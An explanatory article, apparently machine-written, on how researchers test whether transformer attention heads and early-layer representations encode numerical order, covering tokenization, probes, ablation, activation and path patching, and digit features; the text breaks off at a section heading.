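# How transformer attention heads represent numerical order in early layers

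## What numerical order means inside a transformer

A language model predicts how a text continues, one small piece at a time. Given "1 2 3", it will usually predict "4", so something inside it must represent that the numbers ascend. Almost all current language models are transformers, neural networks made of stacked layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which carry information from one place in the text to another. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers like because it is small and open, has 144 attention heads. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse engineer trained networks, want to find which head, if any single one, carries the information that the numbers ascend.

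"Order" can mean the size of a number (7 is more than 5), whether a list of numbers is in sequence (1 2 3 rather than 8 1 4), or a token's place in the text (first, second, third).

### Size, orderliness and place

In the list "1 2 3", the "3" is the largest number, comes third, and follows "2" in counting order, so a component that responds strongly to it could be tracking any of these properties. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) replaced such lists with random ones like "8 1 4", which still contain numbers but don't form a sequence. In "8 1 4", the largest number comes first, the third number is between the other two in size, and no number is one more than the number before it.

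A sequence can be ordered in the loose sense that it ascends, or in the stricter sense that it counts up by one. "2 5 9" is ordered only in the loose sense, and "8 1 4" in neither. A head that reacts to "1 2 3" but not to "8 1 4" may be sensitive to ascent, or merely to neighbouring values (a "2" somewhere before a "3"). Lan and colleagues also tried repeats and permutations in place of random numbers, and found the same components to be most important. This gives more confidence about which heads matter, but doesn't establish which property they respond to.

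A number has a size even when it isn't part of a list. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) fitted a linear regression from the internal vectors of Mistral-7B, an open model, to the logarithm of the number in the text. The fit was almost perfect ($R^2$ above 0.998) on a dataset of decimals and scientific notation, but $R^2$ was only 0.51 on numbers from real scientific papers, which play many more roles in a sentence. The lower figure is probably more realistic. Either way, a model can hold a usable record of a number's size without any sequence.

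Position in the sequence is another kind of order, because a head can use it while ignoring what the tokens are. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) defines the distinction by what happens when the earlier tokens of a text are shuffled. A head acts positionally if each slot keeps the attention score it had, and symbolically if the scores move with the tokens. For example, if "1 2 3" becomes "2 1 3", a positional head that looks one step back from the "3" now attends to the "1", whereas a symbolic head that looks for a "2" still attends to the "2", which is now at the front. The paper also proves that a head can behave both ways on one input only if it spreads its attention evenly.

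Place can also mean order of mention rather than a count of tokens. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), models that read a list of four, six or eight facts addressed each fact by its order of mention. Intervening on the internal vector for a given place in that order steered the answer to the fact in that place, most reliably for the first fact (82 to 95% of the time in a Qwen model). Size and place can interact. In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026), small transformers learned a toy task in which a head at the token "6" attends six positions back, so the number's value determines a distance in the text.

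### How a number becomes tokens

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. Whether "12" is one token or two matters a good deal when studying numerical order.

GPT-2's tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large corpus into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Numbers that appear often become single tokens, and how often a number appears follows no numerical rule. The blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) shows that every integer up to 521 has its own token, as does every year from 1930 to 2020, but 2249 is split into "2" and "249", 2250 into "22" and "50", and 2251 into "225" and "1". *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) shows similar irregularity in GPT-3, where 710 may have its own token while 711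 does not.

Meta's Llama-2 splits every number into single digits, and Alibaba followed that example for its Qwen models, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). Meta switched to groups of up to three digits for Llama 3, according to Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*.

| Model | 9 | 12 | 2249 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 | 12 | 2 · 249 |
| Llama-2, Qwen2.5 | 9 | 1 · 2 | 2 · 2 · 4 · 9 |
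| Llama 3 | 9 | 12 | 224 · 9 |

Recent models still differ in how they split numbers into tokens. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) lists Qwen3.8 as using one digit per token and MiniMax-M3.1-Flash as using groups of up to three. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts from September 2026 for two of Anthropic's Claude models, and these are consistent with groups of three digits counted from the start of the number.

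GPT-2 folds a space into the number after it, so "1 2 3" is three tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* notes that Qwen2.5 keeps the space before a number as a separate token. The same string is then five tokens, and the "3" is the third number but the fifth token.

When a number is split into digit tokens, a transformer that reads from left to right cannot distinguish 6 from 60 at the "6" of "60". The number's size is only settled at its last digit, where attention has to combine it with the earlier digits. Researchers choose prompts that work around this. Lan and colleagues used the numerals 1 to 12 on GPT-2 Small but only 1 to 9 on Llama-2-7B, where 10, 11 and 12 take two tokens each. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pick the larger of two two-digit numbers, and chose pairs with different first digits so that an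 effect would show in the first token of the answer.

Tokenization also affects how a model produces its output. To continue "10 11 12", GPT-2 must predict "13" in one step, whereas a model with single-digit tokens can predict the "1" first and then the "3". In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) tested the effects of input and output tokenization separately. They trained small four-layer transformers on three-digit addition, with every combination of whole-number and single-digit tokens for input and output. They wrote numbers with the units digit first, so that no digit of the answer depended on a later one. At the equals sign, linear classifiers could read all three digits of the answer from models that output it as a single token, but only the first digit from models that output one digit at a time. The input format made little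 difference.

These are toy models doing addition, so the result may not fully carry over to large models continuing a sequence. It is still a reason to be cautious when comparing a finding in GPT-2 with one in Qwen, though papers rarely show such caution. Of 120 recent papers on numerical reasoning that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed, 11 mentioned how the models they tested tokenize numbers, and 83 compared models across the two tokenization regimes without noting the difference.

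### The path of one token

To process the final "3" of "1 2 3", GPT-2 Small looks up the token's embedding, a vector of 768 learned numbers, and adds a second learned vector that encodes the position. The model does not compute the embedding from the value 3. In *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026) point out that models learn a token's embedding from the texts in which the token occurs, independently of the value it denotes. They ask how often 153 would have to appear before a model could learn how it differs from 154.

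The sum of the two vectors is the starting state of the residual stream, the vector that each position keeps throughout the model. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Every component reads from it through a linear map and adds its result back in, and that result stays there unless a later component cancels it. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so many heads can write to the same vector without interfering with each other.

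Attention comes first in each layer, and it is the only step at which positions exchange information. Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. The head computes a query from $x_i$ and a key from every $x_j$ up to and including position $i$, scores each pair by a dot product, and uses the scores to weight what it brings back:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

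Here $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, $d$ is the dimension of the head's queries and keys, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$.

Researchers study the two parts of the formula separately. The QK circuit, $W_Q^{\top} W_K$, determines which positions attend to which. The OV circuit, $W_O W_V$, determines what the head writes once it attends. At our "3", the QK circuit might put most of the weight on the "2". The OV circuit might then write a copy of the "2", a signal that a number came before, or something that favours the "3" as the next output. An attention pattern is evidence about the QK circuit only, so a head that attends from each number to the previous one may still write nothing useful about order.

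Llama and Qwen models instead add position inside attention, using rotary encoding. This rotates queries and keys by angles that grow with position, so an attention score depends on how far apart two tokens are. Some of the rotations are fast and some are slow. Urrutia and colleagues found that in the Gemma-2, Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, heads that match content rely on the slow rotations, while heads that pick out a position rely on moderately fast ones.

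A head's name gives its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so head 4.4 is the fifth head in the fifth layer. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, numbered 0.0 to 11.11, and Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, numbered 0.0 to 31.31.

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) follows attention. It is a feed-forward block made up of a linear map, a nonlinear function, and another linear map, and it processes each position separately. At the "3", it can use information about the "2" only if an attention head has already copied it there, but it can combine that information with what is at the "3" in ways a linear map cannot. This matters for comparing sizes because whether $a$ is greater than $b$ is not a linear function of $a$ and $b$. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Hindupur and colleagues found that one head copies the first number to the position of the second, and MLPs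 do the comparison.

After the last layer adds its output, the model multiplies the residual stream at the last position by an output matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, "4" has the highest probability.

### Why the early layers matter

Before the first attention layer runs, the residual stream at each position encodes only that position's token and its place in the sequence. The residual stream at a "3" therefore contains no information about a "2" elsewhere in the sequence. An attention head, or a component that uses a head's output, must compute any relation between two numbers, such as "larger than" or "next after".

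A head in the first layer can already score pairs of tokens. Elhage and colleagues show that, leaving position aside, its QK circuit amounts to a fixed table with an entry for every pair of tokens, about 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. Training could well put a high score in the entry where "3" is the query and "2" is the key. But a first-layer head cannot use the output of other heads. Heads from the second layer on can, because they read a residual stream to which earlier heads have added. By then the residual stream at "2" may contain the information that a "1" came before it, and a head at "3" can use that information. This is one way a transformer can detect that three numbers form a run.

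Each token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the opening "1" has exactly the same internal vectors in "1 2 3" as in "1 9 4". Any information the model has about the list's order is therefore in the vectors of the later numbers and the tokens after them.

Lan and colleagues count head 4.4 of GPT-2 Small, which attends between members of a sequence when they are in order, among the early heads. The layers below it contain 48 heads and four MLPs, so it can use more than the raw tokens. Its counterpart in Llama-2-7B, head 5.25, has 160 heads and five MLPs below it. The two heads differ in relative depth, however. Head 4.4 is a third of the way up GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, which would correspond to layer 10 or 11 in Llama-2-7B, while head 5.25 is less than a sixth of the way up that model's 32 layers.

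There is no agreed boundary between early and later layers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) labels layer 5 of the 32-layer Llama-3-8B "early", layer 8 "early-primary" and layer 16 "mid-primary". If "early" means before the midpoint, heads 4.4 and 5.25 clearly qualify, while the copying head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in layer 14 of 28, is at the midpoint.

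## How researchers test whether a head encodes order

"This head encodes order" can mean that the head's output contains information about order, that the model uses that information, or that the model needs it. A head's output can contain the information that a list ascends even if no later component uses it. Even if a later component does use it, the model may still answer correctly without it because another head supplies the same information. Attention patterns and probes provide evidence only about whether the information is present. To show that the model uses or needs it, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe the effect on the output.

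### Reading attention patterns

The easiest test is to look at where a head attends. Lan and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small prompts with months in calendar order and numerals in random order, and averaged each head's attention over many such prompts. If months attend to earlier months but numerals do not attend to earlier numerals, the head is a candidate sequence-member detection head. If both attend to their own kind, it is only a similar-member head. A head that favours months regardless of order would also pass, so the test must be repeated with the numerals in order and the months shuffled.

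An attention pattern is weak evidence about what the model does with the tokens. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews the work that established this. In 2019, Jain and Wallace constructed attention distributions that were very different from the learned ones but gave identical predictions, and Michel and colleagues found that the heads with the highest average attention were not necessarily the ones a model needed.

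A head with the expected attention pattern can lower a model's accuracy. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) picked heads by attention pattern in three open models and then disabled them. One task gave the cities where two people live and asked for one of the cities. In Pythia 1B, disabling the five heads that best matched the expected pattern raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and showed the expected pattern only secondarily.

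### Scoring what a head writes

Researchers can also examine the OV circuit without running the model on a full prompt. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, take a single token $t$, such as "Monday", and compute

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

Here $W_E$ embeds the token, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP, $W_{OV}$ is the head's OV circuit and $W_U$ is the output matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" scores higher than any other day. Its successor score is the proportion of tokens for which it passes, across numerals, number words, days, months and letters. A head that passes for more than half of them counts as a successor head.

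Lan and colleagues use the same name for a slightly different score, which measures whether the next number is among the top five tokens in the whole vocabulary. A head that ranks "5" first and "4" second after a "3" fails the first test but passes theirs, so scores from the two papers are not comparable.

Both calculations assume that the head attends entirely to one token, and both capture only the head's direct effect on the output. An early head might pass later heads the information that a smaller number came before. That information doesn't correspond to any particular output token, so the head would probably score near zero. OV scores are a good way to find successor heads, but a low score is weak evidence that a head in layer 1 or 4 doesn't encode order.

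### Probes and control tasks

To probe for order, a researcher runs ordered and shuffled lists through the model, saves a head's output at the last number, and trains a simple classifier on these outputs to tell the two kinds of list apart. If the classifier succeeds on new lists, the head's output contains information that distinguishes ordered lists from shuffled ones.

A probe that distinguishes ordered lists from shuffled ones may not be detecting order. The last number of an ascending list is also its largest, so ordered lists tend to end in bigger numbers than shuffled ones. A probe that uses only the identity of the last token would therefore beat chance. Researchers can avoid this by balancing the data so that each final number ends as many ordered lists as shuffled ones.

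Probes can also memorise words. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task in which every word had a fixed but random label, which a probe can only learn word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

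| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the second could have done nearly as well by memorising. The equivalent test for numbers would be to assign each numeral a random value (7 becomes 52, say) and check whether the probe learns those values almost as easily as the true ones.

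Researchers disagree about whether to judge probes by selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising, and argues that more complex probes are less likely to misjudge what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

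A simpler safeguard is to test the probe on tokens it never saw in training, as *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) does in a study of character counting, so that the probe can't rely on memorised pairs. Numbers suit this approach well. Gould and colleagues trained a probe on numerals alone and tested it on months, days and other sequences. None of these safeguards shows whether the model itself uses the information the probe reads.

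### Ablation and the logit difference

In ablation, researchers replace a head's output and measure how much worse the model performs. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt (resample ablation).

Zero ablation is crude because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), zero has no special meaning for an activation. Later layers were trained on the head's usual output, so some of the damage may come from zero being an unusual input. Mean ablation keeps the part of the head's output that is the same on every prompt and removes the part that varies. Resample ablation inserts a value that the head does produce, so it tends to disturb the model less. Lan and colleagues used mean ablation to find circuits in GPT-2 Small, but used zero ablation when they tested Llama-2-7B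 on a range of mathematical prompts, because some of these had no obvious corrupted version to average over.

Researchers also need to check the code that performs the ablation. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) audited an existing program and found that it zeroed a slice of the attention layer's output after the model had mixed the heads together. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 Small, the effects it assigned to heads were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones ($r = 0.057$), and none of the five heads it ranked as most important were in the correct top five.

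The usual measure of damage is the logit difference. For "1 2 3", Lan and colleagues subtract the logit of "3", the last number shown, from the logit of "4". A component that raises all numbers equally cancels out. The choice of wrong answer matters, though: this difference measures whether the model counts on or repeats itself, and a head that only suppresses "7" would not affect it. They then divide by the intact model's value:

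$$\text{performance score} = \frac{\text{logit difference after ablation}}{\text{logit difference of the intact model}}$$

The ratio becomes unstable when the denominator is near zero. Lan and colleagues kept only prompts for which the model assigned the right answer at least twice the probability of the wrong one, so the intact difference was at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Accuracy is a poorer measure. Huang found that GPT-2 Small scores 0% on simple addition, so accuracy has no room to fall there. The model scores 99.5% on the copying task, where it can lose a good deal of confidence without changing its top answer. Probability is also a flawed measure because, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a logit can raise it by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value.

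### A worked example with a matched-random control

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose GPT-2 Small has a logit difference of 3.0 on a set of number lists, and ablating one head in layer 4 reduces it to 2.0. The performance score is 2.0/3.0, or 67%, and the drop is 33%. This doesn't necessarily mean that the head accounts for a third of the model's ability to continue the list.

A matched-random control repeats the ablation on the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. Here the candidate is a single head in layer 4, which has only 11 others, so we can ablate each of them in turn. The table gives two possible results.

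| Ablated | Logit difference | Performance score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 | 100% | 0% |
| Candidate head | 2.0 | 67% | 33% |
| Each other head, result A | 2.9 on average (2.7 to 3.1) | 97% | 3% |
| Each other head, result B | 2.1 on average (1.5 to 2.7) | 70% | 30% |

The measurement on the candidate head is 33% in both results. The candidate stands out clearly under result A, but not under result B, where removing almost any head from layer 4 does similar damage.

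A single-head test within one layer of GPT-2 Small also can't reach the conventional 5% significance threshold, however large the effect, because the layer has only 12 heads. If all 12 were equally important, the candidate would still do the most damage by chance one time in twelve, or about 8% of the time.

Recent papers test sets of heads, which allows many more random draws than testing single heads does. Xu draws ten random sets for each candidate set, with the same layers, the same size and no shared heads, and reports their mean and spread. The method is harder to use in research on early heads because it works less well in layer 0, where removing any five heads can cripple a model.

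Huang goes further by selecting heads on half of the prompts, testing them on the other half, and comparing them with 1,000 random draws of five heads. Huang ablated heads one at a time and averaged the effects over each set of five. On the copying task, ablating a selected head reduced log-probability by an average of 0.412 nats (natural-log units), compared with 0.051 for heads from the same layers, and no random draw had as high an average. Huang also tested whether the selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The evidence was weak ($p = 0.078$) and got weaker in a larger run ($p = 0.274$), so these heads may be general-purpose parts of the model despite their large effect on copying.

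Large sets of heads bring a different difficulty, because the conclusion can depend almost entirely on the choice of control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B. The group includes more than half the heads in many layers, so any layer-matched control must overlap with it. Ablating the group destroyed 97.1% of the behaviour being tested. Ablating a layer-matched control that shared 222 heads with the group destroyed 90.5%, while ablating a control of equal size drawn from the remaining heads destroyed 2.9%.

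### What the corrupted prompt changes

Mean and resample ablation need replacement values, which for number lists usually come from corrupted prompts. Lan and colleagues replace the list with random numbers, such as "8 1 4" for "1 2 3", and leave all the other words unchanged. The last two numbers are never in sequence, because the model could still predict "5" from a list like "9 3 4".

The replacement values still carry the information that numbers are present. A head that only reports "this is a number" writes much the same thing on both prompts, so ablating it in this way does little. What the experiment detects is sensitivity to the difference between the two prompts, and other corruptions of "1 2 3" would make a different difference:

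| Corrupted prompt | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 1 4 | Numbers are present | Order and values |
| 2 1 3 | The set of numbers and the last number | Order |
| 5 6 7 | Order | Values |
| cat red sun | Three tokens | Order, values and the presence of numbers |

As the first row shows, "8 1 4" removes order but also changes the last number from 3 to 4, so a head that only carries the last number forward will look important even if it doesn't respond to order. "2 1 3" isolates order better because it keeps the last number the same. Lan and colleagues found the same main components when they used permutations, so this flaw probably had little effect on their results.

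In other tasks the choice has made a large difference. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Three heads are known to copy the right name to the output. When the researchers corrupted only the second "John", they missed most of these heads. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method found all three.

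They also compared adding random noise to a token's embedding with replacing the token. Noise made a helpful head in layer 0 look harmful, probably because the first layers receive the noisy embeddings directly. So for early number heads, replacing a number with a different number is safer than adding noise.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run into another. In the version Zhang and Nanda describe, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the corrupted prompt, and then runs the corrupted prompt again with one head's output restored to its clean value. The effect is the share of the lost logit difference ($LD$) that comes back:

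$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term denoising for putting a clean value into the corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising, also called resample ablation, puts a corrupted value into the clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

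Noising and denoising can identify different heads. For example, a late component might predict "4" only if it receives input from both a head that encodes that the list is in order and a head that encodes that the last number is 3. Denoising misses both heads because restoring either one alone in the corrupted run doesn't recover the prediction, but noising finds them because corrupting either one breaks it. If instead two heads both encode order and either is enough, noising one has no effect because the other still supplies the information, while denoising finds both. An ablation study that removes one head at a time is therefore likely to miss order information that is spread redundantly through a model.

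Denoising is also biased against early heads. A late component's clean value already contains the results of all the clean computation below it, so restoring that component alone can recover the correct answer. The early heads that fed it then seem not to matter.

### Path patching

When a researcher patches a head, everything after it can change. Path patching limits the change to one route. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) presents it as a general formalism for claims about where a behaviour happens, and *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the study that mapped the circuit for the John-and-Mary task, gives a concrete procedure:

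1. Run the model on the original and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt with the sending head set to its corrupted value and all other heads frozen at their original values. Save what the receiving component would have computed.
3. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver to that saved value, and measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads blocks every path through them. The MLPs are still recomputed, so a "direct" path may run through several MLPs.

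Unlike ordinary patching, path patching can show whether head 4.4 influences a later head directly or only through a third head. It shows that some information travels along the path, but to find out whether that information is order rather than the value of a number, the researcher again has to vary the corrupted prompt.

### Iterative pruning

Lan and colleagues use these pieces to search for a circuit, the set of components that performs the task. They start with all of GPT-2 Small and ablate one component at a time by replacing its output with its mean over the corrupted prompts. If the performance score falls below 80%, they restore the component. Otherwise, they leave it ablated and test the next one.

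The backward sweep goes from the last layer to the first, testing each layer's MLP and then its heads. The forward sweep goes from the first layer to the last, testing each layer's heads and then its MLP. The researchers alternate the two until a sweep removes nothing. They then use path patching to prune the connections between the remaining components, also with an 80% threshold. The finished circuits are just above the threshold, at 81.0% for numerals and 80.3% for months. For Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, the researchers run only one backward sweep.

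The result depends partly on the order in which researchers test the heads. If two heads do the same job, researchers can remove the first one they test with little loss in performance, but the second then looks indispensable. Lan and colleagues found several slightly different circuits that performed about equally well, although the most important heads appeared in most of them.

Researchers also measure a head's importance by removing it from the finished circuit after ablating everything outside the circuit. That ablation has already removed most heads that might have compensated, so performance probably drops more than it would if the head were removed from the intact model.

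Researchers have not settled how far to trust any one circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that a component's measured effect varies greatly from one input to the next, and that small changes in the data or settings can produce very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites similar instability when researchers only paraphrase the prompts. Méloux and colleagues want papers to routinely report how stable their results are, which the early work on number heads did not do.

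### Moving a head's output to another task

Researchers may be able to decode order from a head with a probe, impair the model by ablating the head, and repair the damage by restoring it. Quirke (2026) argues in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* that these results still don't show that the head carries a reusable piece of computation. A further test is to move the head's output into a prompt that asks for something else and check whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

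Quirke tried this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with prompts that included picking the largest or smallest of several numbers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, restoring head 8.11 reversed 95% of the damage from ablating it on these comparison prompts, but moving its output between prompts with different requests shifted the answer slightly in the wrong direction. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moving a head's output from a prompt about adding times to one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21 nats. But output from a prompt that asked for subtraction, like the target, raised it by 1.34 nats, so the head was carrying something broader than "add".

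None of the heads Quirke tested transferred cleanly. This does not prove that the heads lack the information being tested for, because the method has only limited positive controls. It could add a known task to a Qwen prompt that didn't specify one, but the same vector failed to override an explicit instruction.

A comparable test for a head that detects sequences would copy the head's output on an ascending list into a run on a descending list, then check whether the model starts counting upwards. The control would copy in the head's output on a second descending list instead.

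## What number tokens carry before heads relate them to each other

At the "3" of "1 2 3", an early head starts from the token's embedding and whatever the first MLP adds to it, such as the number's size or whether it is odd. In models where attention runs before the MLP, the MLP's output may already reflect other tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP's output depends only on the token. That output is therefore a good place to look for what a number token carries by itself.

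### An index part and a domain part

"February" is the second item in its sequence, and it is a month. Gould and colleagues tested whether Pythia-1.4B stores these two facts separately. If $i_s$ is the $i$th token of sequence $s$, their hypothesis is

$$\mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E\, i_s) \approx v_i + v_s$$

where "2", "February" and "second" share the index part $v_i$, and all months share the domain part $v_s$.

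They trained two linear maps, one to extract each part, and required the maps to add up to the identity, so that the two parts of any vector sum to the original. In training, they combined the index part of one token with the domain part of another. For example, the index of "February" plus the domain of "Thursday" should behave like "Tuesday". The recombined vector decoded to the right token for all 500 held-out pairs, but these pairs came from the same sequences as the training pairs, so most of the individual tokens had probably appeared in training.

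Roman numerals were a harder test, because the researchers had left them out of training. They added the index part of each numeral from I to XII to the domain part of the first token in each of eight sequences. "IV" with the domain of "Monday" gave "Thursday", and "VIII" with the domain of "January" gave "August". The method worked for every numeral except I, V and X. With the domain of "1", these three gave 9, 22 and 24, which are their positions in the alphabet. A single letter is ambiguous, and the model apparently gives it its alphabetical index, so the failures fit the hypothesis fairly well. In informal tests, the index part of "triangle" decoded to 3 and that of "week" to 7.

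The separation of index from domain is incomplete. When Gould and colleagues passed the recombined vectors through the model's successor head, head 12.0, the output was the correct next token for 90% of the held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the Roman numeral combinations. Sometimes the output had the right index but the wrong domain. For example, combining the index of "III" with the domain of "one" produced "fourth" instead of "four". They suspect that the index map also preserves some domain information, which affects the successor head's output but not direct decoding.

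### Features for the last digit

Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP's outputs to find out what the index part consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, here 512 of them, and rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few. Most of the training tokens were numerals from 0 to 500.

For each numeral, researchers looked for the dictionary direction whose removal most reduced the probability that the successor head gave to the next numeral. Numerals with the same last digit, such as 3, 13 and 23, tended to have the same direction. On average, 58.5% of the numerals in each of these groups shared the group's most common direction. Averaging over 100 training runs, they defined ten "mod-10 features", $f_0$ to $f_9$, one for each remainder after division by 10. They found $f_2$ in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "twelve", "second"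 and "February".

A share of 58.5% is moderate, and a sparse autoencoder can find patterns that the model doesn't use, so the features need independent checks. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of numerals from the same vectors. The probe's ten directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the ten features, whereas unrelated directions in a space this large would average close to 0. The probe also predicted the right last digit for 94 of 102 tokens that weren't numerals, such as number words, months, days and Roman numerals.

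Its eight failures were "January", "December", "Friday", "Saturday", "Sunday", "V", "X" and "XV". "V" and "X" are the ambiguous letters again. "January" probably fails because $f_1$ favours November, the eleventh month, which has the same last digit.

In a third check, which required no training, the researchers removed the first MLP's neurons one at a time and picked out the 16 whose removal most harmed counting on from a numeral. These neurons fired in periodic patterns, most often peaking at every tenth number. With the autoencoder, the researchers also found mod-10 features in Pythia-2.8B and a medium-sized GPT-2.

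Some evidence suggests that the model uses the features. Swapping one for another in a token's vector changed the successor head's output as expected in 89% of cases for the numerals 20 to 29 and 53% for months, provided the new digit was higher than the old one. The swap didn't work for days or letters. Even for numerals, the features aren't enough to determine order, because 3, 13 and 23 all have $f_3$, so a head needs other information to determine which is largest.

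### A single direction for size

The simplest candidate is a direction along which larger numbers lie further out. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted

$$\log_2 x \approx w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the last digit of the number $x$, and $w$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each layer. They used addition questions with numbers of two to ten digits, in two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values from the first layer on. They were not precise, though: in every layer, fewer than half came within 1% of the right number.

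In the first layer of Llama-2-7B, a probe for numerical value predicted almost the same value for numbers of the same length, so it recovered little more than the number of digits. By layer 10, its predictions were close to the true values. Llama-2 uses one token per digit, so even the rough first-layer estimate requires attention to earlier digits. These results are therefore weak evidence that a single token carries a precise size.

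The evidence that the model uses the direction is also weaker than it first appears. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's residual stream along it in layers 14 to 19 and got a larger answer 73% of the time. But they intervened at the end of the question, used the direction for the model's answer rather than for an input number, and counted any larger answer as a success.

Another of their experiments suggests that the model uses separate digits. Replacing the activation at the "3" of "1234" with the one from the same position in "9999" changed the answer as if the number had become 1294, so the model took only the single digit from that position. A probe can read the value 123 there, but if the model had used that value, the replacement should have turned the number into 9994.

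### Digits on circles

*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2025) starts from models' mistakes. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. A model that used a slightly noisy overall value would tend to miss by 1 or 2.

They proposed that each digit has its own circle. If $d_i$ is the $i$th digit of the number, a linear map $P_i$ should give

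$$P_i\, h \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi d_i}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi d_i}{10}\right)$$

and the angle of the resulting point gives the digit. On a circle, 9 is next to 0, as it is on an odometer.

They trained these probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. Averaged over layer 3 and above, the probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The same method in base 5 scored 67% and 72%, and no other base scored above 16%. The result in Mistral may not be surprising, since its tokenizer splits numbers into digits. In Llama 3, every number up to 999 is a single token, so the model must have learned the digits from how people use numbers.

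To test whether the model uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva flipped one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3 of Llama 3 8B. With the prompt "375 + 0 =", flipping the tens digit should give 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and a nearby number in about half. Random replacement would succeed 0.1% of the time, and a comparable edit along the linear size direction succeeded less than 1% of the time. So the digit circles have some effect on the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also gets the number from elsewhere. Levy and Geva say the model may hold several redundant representations, or some information may have moved on before layer 3.

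### A helix

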